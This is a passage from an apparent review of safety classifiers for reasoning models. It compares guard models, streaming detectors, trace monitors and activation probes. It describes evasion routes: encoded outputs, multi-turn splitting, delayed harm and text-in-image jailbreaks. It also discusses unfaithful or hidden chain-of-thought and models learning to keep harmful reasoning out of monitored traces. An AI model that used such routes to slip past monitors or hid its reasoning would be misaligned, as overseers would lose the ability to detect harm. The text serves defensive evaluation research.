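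GuardReasoner's ablation at this size reported 81.01 with reasoning and 74.71 without. The two results with reasoning nearly match, but the two without it differ by almost 7 points, so most of the benefit the ablation attributes to reasoning probably comes from a weak baseline. The released GuardReasoner model, which had longer training and the extra stage on hard examples, scored 82.05 in the LeanGuard evaluation. Even if reasoning explained its entire lead over the labels-only model, the benefit would be 0.63 points.

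There is also some evidence that the verdict is mostly fixed before the reasoning begins. Resampling the reasoning and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. A linear probe on the guard's activations had a confidence of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. The resampling result alone shows only that one chain of reasoning does about as well as another. The fine-tuning comparison is better evidence that the guard can work without reasoning.

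The LeanGuard paper extends its conclusion to models with 3 billion parameters, but its Llama comparisons that use the same base model cover only the smaller size. For the 3-billion-parameter size, it compares the released GuardReasoner, which scores 82.50, with the LeanGuard encoder, which scores 82.90 but has 395 million parameters and a different architecture. This comparison shows that a small encoder can be good enough, but not what reasoning contributes to the larger model.

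The same caution applies to the paper's most dramatic result, that the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items at a 1% false-alarm rate while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. This is probably because once a guard has written an argument for "harmful", the probability of the matching verdict is close to 1. Many items then have almost the same score, so no threshold separates them well. Averaging the scores from several sampled chains of reasoning might help, but it would multiply the computation needed.

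Reasoning looks more useful when a guard has to apply a policy it wasn't trained on. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning. With reasoning, average F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard safety benchmarks and from 0.845 to 0.878 on two benchmarks of custom policies. Almost all of the second gain came from one of those two benchmarks, whose policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in games.

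Much of this benefit may not require reasoning at run time. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. When it classified responses without reasoning first, it scored 0.847 on the standard benchmarks and 0.855 on the custom ones. A model limited to one sentence of reasoning did about as well, scoring 0.841 and 0.854. Full reasoning still did better on custom policies, but there is little reason to spend the extra computation when the policy is fixed.

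The extra time and computation a guard needs to write out its reasoning depend on the comparison. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner generates about 260 tokens per query instead of 17, but with efficient batching this takes 36 milliseconds instead of 14. LeanGuard's claimed hundredfold saving is an estimate of computation, and part of it comes from using a smaller model. A written explanation can also help human reviewers, although the evidence for this in *GuardReasoner* has the same flaw as HaloGuard's relabelling. The annotators re-examined only the guard's apparent errors, and they could see its explanations while doing so.

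### How much the response adds to the prompt

All of these guards read the prompt along with the response, so a high score doesn't show how much the response contributed to it. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent.

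Dropping 56 pairs without a clear label left 41,944 prompt-response pairs, of which 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful. The rate ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. Agreement between them and the judge was fairly good (Fleiss' kappa of 0.72), but one person marked 161 responses as harmful and the other only 103.

Each prompt had a benign or malicious label from its source dataset. These labels agreed with the response labels on 50.46% of pairs, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.06. Kappa is low mostly because 53% of prompts are labeled malicious while only 3.66% of responses are harmful, so it doesn't show that the prompt label is unrelated to harm in the response. Even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, kappa would have been only about 0.065.

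The reported totals imply that roughly 1,500 of the 1,535 harmful responses followed malicious prompts. Flagging every malicious prompt would therefore catch nearly all of the harmful responses, but with many false alarms, since at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Some of those false alarms occur because the prompt and response labels use different definitions. About 84% of the malicious prompts come from two datasets of prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions but don't necessarily request anything harmful.

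Whether a response is harmful also depends on which model receives the prompt. Only 509 prompts led any of the seven models to respond harmfully. Of these, 159 led exactly one model to do so, and 18 led all seven. A detector that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish safe from harmful responses to the same prompt.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their full responses. They tested each classifier on the prompt and response together, and again on the prompt alone, using 6,998 pairs whose prompts did not appear in training. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

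| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | F1, prompt only | F1, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.132 | 0.807 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.538 | 0.654 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.536 | 0.655 |
| DeBERTa injection detector | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.528 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.543 | 0.675 |

Every classifier did better when given the response as well as the prompt. With the prompt alone, the four classifiers other than Llama Guard had precision between 0.46 and 0.49, so more than half of what they flagged was safe. Adding the response raised their precision to between 0.58 and 0.64, and Llama Guard's to 0.75. The section on setting thresholds explains why high precision is hard to achieve when harm is rare.

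Llama Guard's score rose from 0.052 with the prompt alone to 0.885 with the response. The other four classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the same prompts, so prompts do carry useful information about harm. Llama Guard's low score reflects how it handles a missing response more than how well prompts predict harm. Mishra and colleagues suggest that it depends more on the response because its developers built it to judge inputs and outputs.

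The study acknowledges that none of the classifiers was trained on prompts alone, so even the 0.510 that LAYA reached without the response may understate how much the prompt can predict. A fair estimate of the response's contribution would compare a classifier trained with responses to the best one trained without them. Llama Guard's score with the response is 0.375 higher than LAYA's score without it, which is less than half of Llama Guard's apparent gain of 0.833.

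The counts also show how well an ideal prompt-only detector could do. Suppose it flagged every response to the 350 prompts on which at least two models failed. It would flag about 2,450 responses, of which 1,376 would be harmful, for an F1 of about 0.69 on the whole corpus. The four weaker classifiers scored about the same on the test set when given the response. Llama Guard scored higher, at 0.807, which is better evidence that it uses information from the response than its low prompt-only score is.

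Most of the classifiers did poorly without fine-tuning. WildGuard had an AUPRC of 0.615 with the response and Llama Guard had 0.252, while the other three were between 0.08 and 0.36. Since the Gemini judge labelled both the training and test sets, part of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from learning to predict the judge's labels.

### Detecting harm before the response is finished

A provider that waits for the complete response before checking it for harm spends computation on text it may discard, and must either delay the whole answer or risk showing the user harmful text. To see how early a detector could intervene, Mishra and colleagues gave the fine-tuned classifiers only the first part of each response, increasing it in steps of 10%.

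Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with no response to 0.78 with 30% of it and 0.885 with the full text. For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement came within the first 10%. The classifiers were trained only on complete responses, so training on partial ones might improve the early results.

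However, the percentage of final AUPRC that a classifier has reached can overstate how much it has gained from the response, because it may have started well above zero. LAYA starts at 72% of its final AUPRC before it receives any of the response. If it reached 90% after a third of the response, it would have gained only about 64% of the improvement that the full response provides. Llama Guard, which starts near zero, has gained about 87% of its improvement after 30% of the response.

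The experiment also cuts responses at percentages of their full length, which software monitoring a response in progress cannot do because it doesn't know how long the response will be. It has to check after a fixed number of tokens or at the end of each sentence. If refusals are shorter than harmful answers, the length of a 30% excerpt would also help predict which one it came from, and a real monitor wouldn't have this information. Testing at fixed token counts would remove the length difference.

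Much of the early signal may simply reflect whether the response opens by refusing or agreeing. That is useful when the opening matches what follows, but an attacker can ask for a harmless introduction or delay the harmful part until after a check. The study did not test either tactic, nor did it run a complete monitor that decides at each check whether to stop.

Checking a response repeatedly as it is generated can raise the false-alarm rate, because each additional check is another chance to flag a safe response. Ten independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would stop about 9.6% of safe responses. Checks on the same response are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold chosen for a single check on the full response could still be too low. The provider needs to set the threshold by running all the checks on complete safe responses and counting how many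 responses are flagged at least once.

Some detectors are designed to work on partial text. Mishra and colleagues report that a streaming monitor by Li, Sheng and colleagues, trained on 29,000 pairs with token-level labels, reached a macro F1 of at least 0.95 after seeing about 18% of the response on average. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard adds two classification heads to a language model. *SalamahBench* explains that these heads output a safety label and a harm category after each token, using only the text so far. The Qwen team reports that this version is only modestly less accurate than the generative one.

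SentGuard, a 2026 detector, instead waits for the end of each sentence before giving a verdict. According to the model card hosted by FriendliAI, the timing of these verdicts depends on how the software splits the text. For example, a splitter that ignores Chinese punctuation will not divide a Chinese response into sentences, so the monitor could be unable to intervene early.

Even a good streaming detector lets some text through before it has enough evidence. Providers can hold back the first part of the response until the first check passes, which delays every answer slightly. Mishra and colleagues also suggest rejecting prompts in the most severe categories before generation starts. This causes more false alarms, but the model never generates a response to a rejected prompt.

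### Harm that a response-level detector misses

Even a better response-level detector could not find harm that appears only in the reasoning trace, because that text is not in its input. It can also miss harm that is in the response but encoded. A user might ask for an answer in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, or in a code defined earlier in the conversation. A large generative guard may be able to decode a familiar format, but a small classifier trained on ordinary text is less likely to. Decoding known formats before classification would help with Base64, but not with a code the user invented, because a detector that does not see the earlier messages lacks the key.

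A user could also spread a harmful request over several turns, asking for materials in one message, preparation in the next and assembly in a third, so that no single answer looks dangerous. Qwen3Guard can take the earlier conversation as input, but it classifies the latest response. A guard that can read the whole conversation might still miss the pattern if each response in its training data was labeled in isolation. If the user splits the request across separate conversations, the provider would have to link them before any guard could read the full request. The seven-model study used only single prompts, so its results don't cover attacks of this kind.

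Even within one response, harmful text may come after the detector's input limit. LeanGuard matched the smallest GuardReasoner with a limit of 512 tokens, which its developer attributes to the texts in public benchmarks being short or having the decisive content early. With that limit, a detector would miss harm that first appears several pages into a long answer. Splitting the answer into overlapping sections would let the encoder cover all of it, but each extra section could cause a false alarm.

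## Detecting harm from the written reasoning

The simplest way to check a reasoning trace is to give it to a guard model in place of the response. Guards trained on responses tend to do badly at this because traces are longer and less direct.

Li and colleagues compared the length of unsafe traces with that of unsafe answers from two standard benchmarks. Almost all the answers in one benchmark had fewer than 250 tokens, and most in the other had fewer than 500. Many of the traces had more than 500 tokens and some had more than 3,000, so a harmful paragraph would make up a much smaller share of the text.

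In a trace, the model also often tries an idea and then drops it, so words such as "wait", "however" and "instead" are more common than in final responses. A model might name a dangerous method and then reject it, or it might work out the method in detail and then refuse. Both traces mention the method and end with a refusal, so the guard has to judge whether the middle of the trace would help someone cause harm.

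In one example, a user asks how public data could reveal a chief executive's home address and family details, presenting the request as privacy education. The model's trace begins with a reminder not to give steps that someone could misuse, but then describes sources of private information in detail. Llama Guard and WildGuard both classified the trace as safe.

### Guards built for answers

In a pilot study, Li and colleagues tested six existing guards on 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces from four commercial models, each paired with the user's question. Three experts labelled the items by majority vote (Fleiss' kappa of 0.72), and about half were unsafe. The published results cover three of the four source models. For all three, every guard had a lower F1 on traces than on answers, by 0.2 to 35.2 points.

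| F1 on answers, then on traces | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3%, 23.0% | 34.9%, 18.9% | 44.7%, 29.3% |
| WildGuard | 53.9%, 21.4% | 65.3%, 52.7% | 67.3%, 53.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3%, 3.5% | 43.6%, 37.1% | 57.9%, 52.3% |

A detector that flagged every item would have beaten nearly all of these scores. Its recall would be 100% and its precision would equal p, the share of items that are unsafe, so its F1 would be 2p / (1 + p), or 66.7% when p is 50%. Of the pilot's 36 scores, only WildGuard's 67.3% on answers from Grok 3 is higher.

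This suggests that the guards missed most of the harm, though it doesn't make them worse than flagging everything, which would block every safe trace. Llama Guard 4's F1 of 29.3% on traces from Grok 3 implies a recall of 17% to 21%, assuming that at least half of its flags were correct. The study reports F1 only for each guard's own verdicts, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would have caught many more unsafe traces without too many false alarms.

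Length doesn't fully explain the low recall either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces averaged only 228 tokens, and the guards caught just 4% to 36% of its unsafe traces with at most 128 tokens. Li and colleagues read some of these traces and found that Claude had framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while still including information that someone could misuse.

### Whole traces, segments and votes

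A guard can judge the whole trace at once or judge segments of it separately. Reading the whole trace preserves the context, but a short harmful passage may have little effect on the verdict. Judging segments makes such a passage harder to miss, but requires a rule for combining the verdicts.

The strictest rule is to flag the trace if the guard flags any segment. False alarms then accumulate, as they do with repeated checks on a streamed response. If a safe trace has n segments, each with a false-alarm rate f, and the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate for the whole trace is

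1 − (1 − f)^n

If each segment of a harmless trace has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 18.2% for 20 segments and 63.4% for 100, so longer traces cause more false alarms. Errors within a trace are rarely independent, however, so the true rate for 20 segments could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors all fall on the same few traces, to 20%, if no trace has more than one.

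Voting reduces false alarms by requiring the guard to flag several segments. The table below assumes a trace of 20 segments and a guard that catches 90% of harmful segments and flags 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors.

| Rule for flagging the trace | No harmful segments | One harmful segment | Five harmful segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any segment flagged | 18.2% | 91.7% | Over 99.9% |
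| At least two flagged | 1.7% | 15.8% | Over 99.9% |
| More than half flagged | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Requiring two flags removes most of the false alarms and loses almost no detections when the harm is spread over several segments, but it misses most traces with only one harmful segment. A majority vote works only when most of the trace is harmful. Such traces may be common, since most sentences in HarmThoughts count as harmful. But a majority vote would miss an otherwise harmless trace that contains one dangerous detail, which is a case people often cite as a reason to read traces.

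Another option is to score each trace by its highest-scoring segment and, as with streamed responses, choose the threshold using complete safe examples. This threshold would have to be much stricter than one for single segments, which would probably reduce recall. For example, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% over 20 independent segments would require a rate of about 0.05% for each segment.

Li and colleagues compared the first two approaches on 200 traces but did not test voting. They split each trace into windows of 100 tokens and flagged the trace if a guard flagged any window.

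| Guard | F1, whole trace | F1, any window flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 50.7% | 76.7% |
| WildGuard | 63.9% | 85.3% |
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | 92.5% | Not tested |

Splitting the trace raised F1 by more than 20 points for both older guards without new training, so much of their weakness on traces comes from how people apply them. The false-alarm rate is not reported. If half of these traces were unsafe, WildGuard's F1 of 85.3% could mean 95% recall with 28% false alarms or 80% recall with 8% false alarms, and a provider would see these as very different detectors.

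The remaining gap to ReasoningShield may come partly from lost context. A window that lists ways to disable an alarm looks worse without the previous window, in which the model decided not to reveal them. Li and colleagues also argue that checking windows is less efficient than their single pass, but their timings only partly support this. ReasoningShield takes 5.77 seconds per trace because it writes out an analysis, whereas Llama Guard 3 takes 0.18 seconds per input. In the time ReasoningShield takes to check one trace, Llama Guard 3 could check about 32 windows one after another, while WildGuard, at 1.49 seconds per input, could check only three.

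### How ReasoningShield learns to judge traces

Li and colleagues trained ReasoningShield, a pair of guard models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, specifically on reasoning traces. Each model reads the question and the trace, writes an analysis, and assigns one of three levels of harm.

- Level 0 is safe. The trace deals with a harmless question, rejects a harmful one, or offers nothing that someone could misuse.
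- Level 0.5 is potentially harmful. The trace hints at a harmful method but lacks the details needed to carry it out, for example by mentioning that a bomb requires explosive materials.
- Level 1 is harmful. The trace contains instructions or practical guidance that would directly help someone cause harm.

The training set has 7,000 pairs of questions and traces. Most of the questions come from two safety benchmarks, and 1,064 come from a set of ordinary instructions, included to discourage the guard from flagging too much. Four open models wrote the traces. Three other language models then labelled them, going sentence by sentence before giving an overall judgment. People relabelled the roughly 3% of traces on which the three models gave three different answers.

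Training has two stages. In the first, the guard learns to reproduce the analysis and verdict for 4,358 traces on which all three labelling models agreed. The second stage uses the other 2,642 traces, which are harder. Each comes with two analyses, one leading to the right label and one to a wrong label, and the guard learns to prefer the right one through direct preference optimization. Xiang and colleagues, who use the same method for GuardTrace-VL, write the loss for one pair as

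L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[p(right) / p_ref(right)] − log[p(wrong) / p_ref(wrong)]

Here p is the probability that the guard assigns to a whole analysis and verdict, and p_ref is the probability from a copy of the guard frozen before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to Δ. The guard and its copy start out identical, so Δ is initially 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the guard makes the right analysis more likely relative to the wrong one. The smaller ReasoningShield reached an F1 of 86.3% on traces with this stage, compared with 76.8% for supervised training alone on the same amount of data.

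Three researchers labelled the test set's 2,200 pairs without help from a model (Fleiss' kappa of 0.75). Four of the eight source models also wrote training traces, and the other four are commercial models. Li and colleagues dropped any trace on which no two researchers agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases, so the scores are probably a little higher than they would be on all traces.

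### What the 91.8% measures

The larger guard's headline F1 of 91.8% covers only traces from the open models. Its F1 on the commercial models' traces is 81.4%. Both figures count level 0.5 as unsafe.

| Detector | F1, open models' traces | F1, commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | 91.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's prompt | 89.0% | 82.5% |
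| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's prompt | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard's prompt | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| MD-Judge | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |

Li and colleagues emphasize that ReasoningShield leads Llama Guard 4 by 35.6 points and GPT-4o by 15.8, but its leads over stronger baselines were smaller. Llama Guard 4 had the second-lowest score of the nine older fine-tuned guards on the open models' traces, while the best of them, MD-Judge, trailed ReasoningShield by 11.7 points. GPT-4o trailed by 15.8 points only when it used Llama Guard's prompt, which describes a different policy. With the prompt that defines the three levels, it trailed by 4 points on open models' traces and about 1 point on commercial models' traces, where Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than ReasoningShield.

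Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from using the benchmark's definition of harm. ReasoningShield learned this definition from thousands of examples, while the older guards learned other definitions. Of the 962 unsafe traces in the test set, 334 are only potentially harmful. A guard that flagged only traces with actionable help, but made no other errors, would miss all 334 and get an F1 of 79%. The definition does not explain everything, though. Gemma 3, another language model, did worse with the new prompt, falling from 81.6% to 73.7% on the open models' traces.

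GuardReasoner is a fairer baseline because its two smaller versions start from the same Llama models and also go through supervised and preference training. ReasoningShield beats them by 8.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.6 at 3 billion. However, GuardReasoner was trained on prompts and responses labelled under other policies, so the comparison combines the benefit of training on traces with the benefit of matching the labels. Li and colleagues did not separate the two by training one of these Llama models on answers labelled with the three levels and testing it on traces.

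There is some evidence that ReasoningShield learned to judge harm beyond its own labelling scheme. On samples of answers from two other benchmarks, scored against those benchmarks' labels, the larger version has an average F1 of 85.0%, compared with 83.0% for MD-Judge and 80.1% for WildGuard. This ability may not depend on its training on reasoning traces.

ReasoningShield's false-alarm rate could be a bigger practical problem. It labels 89.6% of the safe test traces as safe and flags the other 10.4%. At that rate, if only 1% of a provider's traces were unsafe, more than nine out of ten flags would be false alarms, even if it caught every unsafe trace.

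Li and colleagues also tested detectors on disguised traces, rewriting each of 100 risky traces in five ways, including substituting slang for sensitive words, inserting random characters and adopting an academic style. They report an F1 of 93.2% for ReasoningShield and 50.0% for Llama Guard 4. But all 500 rewritten traces are unsafe, so false alarms are impossible and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Recall is more informative, at 87.3% for ReasoningShield and 33.3% for Llama Guard 4. ReasoningShield looks much harder to fool, but this test does not measure whether it would also flag safe traces that use slang or academic language.

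### Reading the image, question, trace and answer together

GuardTrace-VL, the detector by Xiang and colleagues, takes the whole exchange as input, including any image the user sent. An image can change what a trace means. In the locked electrical box example, a text-only guard may not detect that the "box" belongs to a utility company.

Xiang and colleagues built the data by adding images to text questions from safety benchmarks. Some images were unrelated to the question, some matched it, and some contained the harmful request as printed text, a known way to get around safety training. Three open models answered the questions, and three other models labelled the exchanges on the same three-level scale as ReasoningShield. The final training set has 9,862 exchanges.

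The training procedure is also similar. The detector first learned from 4,625 exchanges on which the labelling models agreed, then from preference pairs for 4,950 exchanges on which they split two to one. A third stage added 287 exchanges that the models had labelled three different ways, with experts settling the label, and 726 that the detector still got wrong after the second stage. On the main part of the test set, the first stage produced nearly all of the improvement, raising F1 from 43.6% to 89.9%. F1 then rose to 92.2% after the second stage and 93.3% after the third.

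GuardTrace-VL reaches an F1 of 93.1% on the full test set of 2,000 exchanges. The reported gain of 13.5 points is over Llama Guard 4, the best of the older guards tested. GPT-5, given the same prompt as GuardTrace-VL, was the strongest baseline at 88.9%, about 4 points lower. About 54% of the exchanges are unsafe, so flagging every exchange would give an F1 of about 70%.

The test labels may favour GuardTrace-VL somewhat. The three models that labelled its training data also proposed the test labels, which experts then checked. The experts may have accepted a proposed label in borderline cases where they would otherwise have chosen another.

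Two further ablations test the images and the labelling prompt. In the first, Xiang and colleagues replaced the images with written captions and gave the exchanges to text-only guards. On the questions with jailbreak images, ReasoningShield scored 88.9% with captions, against 92.4% for GuardTrace-VL with the images. They conclude that captions lose important visual information, but the two guards were also trained on different data. Testing GuardTrace-VL with captions instead of images would have isolated the effect.

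For the second, they varied the instructions to one of the labelling models and compared its labels with those of experts on 150 exchanges. Its F1 fell from 82.8% to 70.5% when it gave a label without first writing an analysis. Li and colleagues found a similar drop, from 88.0% to 72.3%, when they removed the step-by-step analysis from their prompt for Qwen2.5-72B. Writing an analysis first therefore seems to help general-purpose models that judge traces from instructions alone. Fine-tuned guards can skip this step when judging responses, possibly because they have already learned the task from examples.

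None of the reported ablations removes the trace, and every baseline received the question, trace and answer, so it is unclear how much the trace contributed to the 93.1%. The same detector might have done nearly as well if it had been trained and tested on questions and answers alone.

Xiang and colleagues also tested their detector, GuardTrace-VL, on text by adapting ReasoningShield's test set. They revised its labels to cover both the trace and the answer, which raised the number of unsafe items only from 948 to 976 out of about 2,000. Some label changes could have cancelled out, and they rechecked only the ambiguous cases. Still, the two sets of labels are probably too similar to show what a detector gains from reading the answer as well as the trace. On the revised labels, ReasoningShield scored 90.2% and GuardTrace-VL 88.1%.

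### When the reasoning is hidden or misleading

All of this assumes the detector has access to the trace. As the first section described, customers of the largest closed models usually get a summary or nothing. Outside evaluators do slightly better. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and rated all three as giving only partial access to raw traces and details of model architecture. Fuller access has a precedent in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which several developers shared raw traces under agreed terms.

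Even a full trace might not reflect the computation that produced the answer. This is a problem for a detector that uses the trace to predict an unsafe response, because a misleading trace can lead it to the wrong prediction. A detector that judges the trace itself doesn't need the trace to be faithful, since instructions for making a weapon are harmful whether or not the model used them to write its answer.

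*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in the trace. First, a model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token. It can return to the earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

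The first reason is stronger, but it applies only to hard tasks, and many requests for harmful content are not hard in this sense. A model that has memorized how to make a Molotov cocktail can write the recipe without planning, so its trace may contain nothing suspicious. This might explain some cases where a safe trace precedes an unsafe answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require written reasoning. Even on hard tasks, the model may not write down the part of its reasoning that would reveal harm.

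Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each with its own test.

| Problem | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization after the fact | The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification | Add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it |
| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra tokens to compute its answer, but their meaning doesn't match the computation | Alter or remove parts of the trace and measure the effect on the answer |
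| Hidden encoding | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader wouldn't notice | Paraphrase the trace and check whether performance drops |

No single test covers all three, and a guard that passes tests for each could still miss harm. The reasoning in a trace can also mislead a guard. If the model argues at length that a request is legitimate research, the guard may label the trace safe despite its harmful details.

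Training can make traces less informative. Developers usually reward reasoning models for their final answers, so traces can contain things that would be penalized in an answer. If developers also reward traces for looking safe, a model may learn to keep harmful reasoning out of the trace without changing its behaviour. Using GuardTrace-VL to provide feedback during training, as Xiang and colleagues suggest, could carry this risk. Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising traces might also lead models to reason more safely, and call for research on the trade-off. At a minimum, anyone who trains a model against a trace detector should measure harm in the model's answers separately, because the detector could flag fewer traces either when the model reasons more safely or when it leaves harmful reasoning out of the trace.

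The reasoning of some recent models may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. These assessments come mostly from the developers' own tests, which differ too much between companies to compare directly. Many of the tests look for sabotage by agents, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful content.

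## Predicting an unsafe response from activations during reasoning

A guard can read a trace accurately and still be wrong about the response that follows. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a small open model reasons that a request is illegal and that it should not respond, but then gives harmful instructions. Chan and colleagues tested whether the model's activations during reasoning predict its response better than the trace text does.

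### How the probe works

Chan and colleagues built and trained their probe in six steps.

1. The source model receives a harmful prompt and reasons up to a fixed budget, which was 500 tokens in most tests.
2. Software splits the trace into sentences and makes a partial trace ending at each one: the first sentence, the first two sentences, and so on.
3. The model writes a response from each partial trace, as if it had stopped reasoning there. The benchmark's automated judge labels this response safe or unsafe.
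4. The software records the model's last-layer activations at the final token of each partial trace.
5. Principal component analysis reduces these activations, typically thousands of numbers, to 50. It does this by finding the 50 directions in which the training activations vary most.
6. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the 50 numbers.

The probability it computes is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

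Here z is the list of 50 numbers, w contains a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. If w·z + b is −1.2, the probability of a safe response is 23%, so the probe predicts an unsafe one.

The probe worked with as few as 50 training examples, and it beat a small neural network at every training size up to 2,000. It may need so little data because only its 50 weights and the constant depend on the labels.

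Because of the third step, most of the labels describe what the model would have said if its reasoning had stopped early. The 313 prompts in StrongREJECT produced 10,263 examples for one model, or about 33 per prompt. Neighbouring examples are nearly identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training data in the test set. Chan and colleagues avoided this by testing on prompts the probe had not seen.

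### People and text monitors on the same task

The study covers five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three are from the s1.1 series, which learned to reason from 1,000 science and mathematics examples, and two are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. None had further safety training, and most of their responses to harmful prompts were unsafe. The prompts came from StrongREJECT and two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

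Seven computer science graduate students also tried to make the same predictions on 60 test items. Those who first studied 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 0.52, and those who did not averaged 0.57. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, scored higher than both groups and GPT-4.1 with the examples in its prompt. Some students relied on the length of the trace or on words such as "illegal", but said afterwards that neither was a consistent guide.

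This comparison used only 60 test responses. If they had the same mix of labels as the full StrongREJECT data, only about 16 were safe, and F1 here measures how well a predictor finds those 16. The students' accuracy of 76% to 78% would then be barely better than the 73% they could have got by answering "unsafe" every time.

The larger comparison used three kinds of text monitor. GPT-4.1-nano read the prompt and trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. ModernBERT, an encoder, learned the task from labelled traces. The third kind was the benchmarks' own judges, which normally label responses. Chan and colleagues had them label the trace instead and used that label as the prediction. The table also gives the F1 of a predictor that always answers "safe".

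| F1 for safe responses | Always "safe" (calculated) | GPT-4.1-nano | Best other text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongREJECT | 42.5 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 39.2 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 49.7 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongREJECT | 24.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongREJECT | 61.9 | 51.6 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongREJECT | 37.0 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
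| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongREJECT | 41.1 | 37.7 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

The probe has the highest F1 in every row, leading the best text monitor by 5.6 to 19.1 points.

### What the F1 scores leave out

Chan and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive class, so their F1 measures how well a method identifies safe responses, not unsafe ones. Their chance baseline randomly labels responses "safe" at the rate that safe responses occur in the training data. Its expected F1 is about equal to that rate, so its score of 27.0 on the first row implies that about 27% of responses were safe. Always answering "safe" would give an F1 of 2 × 0.27 / 1.27, or 42.5%, a higher baseline. GPT-4.1-nano scores about 10 points above this baseline on that row and below it on two others.

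An F1 of 69.1 doesn't determine how many unsafe responses the probe would catch. With 27% of responses safe, that score is consistent with catching 89% of unsafe responses while wrongly flagging 31% of safe ones, or catching 80% while wrongly flagging 19%. Every prompt in the study is harmful, so neither false-alarm rate would describe ordinary traffic.

The choice of threshold may account for some of the probe's lead. The probe's training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which tends to make it predict "safe" more often, while GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts had no such adjustment. AUPRC covers all thresholds, and its results are more mixed. The probe leads clearly on all three benchmarks for s1.1-7B and on StrongREJECT for s1.1-32B. It is about level with the best text classifier for s1.1-14B (58.6 against 58.4) and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (52.7 against 53.2), and behind it for R1-Distill-Llama-8B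 (54.2 against 61.1).

The bigger problem is that the probe was trained on labelled examples of the source model's behaviour, while most of the text monitors were not. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1-nano was given only instructions. The benchmark judges were trained to recognise harmful text, so they in effect predicted the trace label and would be wrong whenever a model reasoned harmfully and then refused. OpenAI's usage policy blocked an attempt to fine-tune GPT-4.1 for the task.

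That leaves ModernBERT as the only text monitor with comparable training. Its scores had a standard deviation of up to 12.8 points between runs and were below the "always safe" baseline in three of the seven rows. Its reported scores for s1.1-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on StrongREJECT are also identical to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error. Because ModernBERT is a weak baseline, we can learn little from it about how well a good trained text monitor would do.

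### Whether activations add anything to the text

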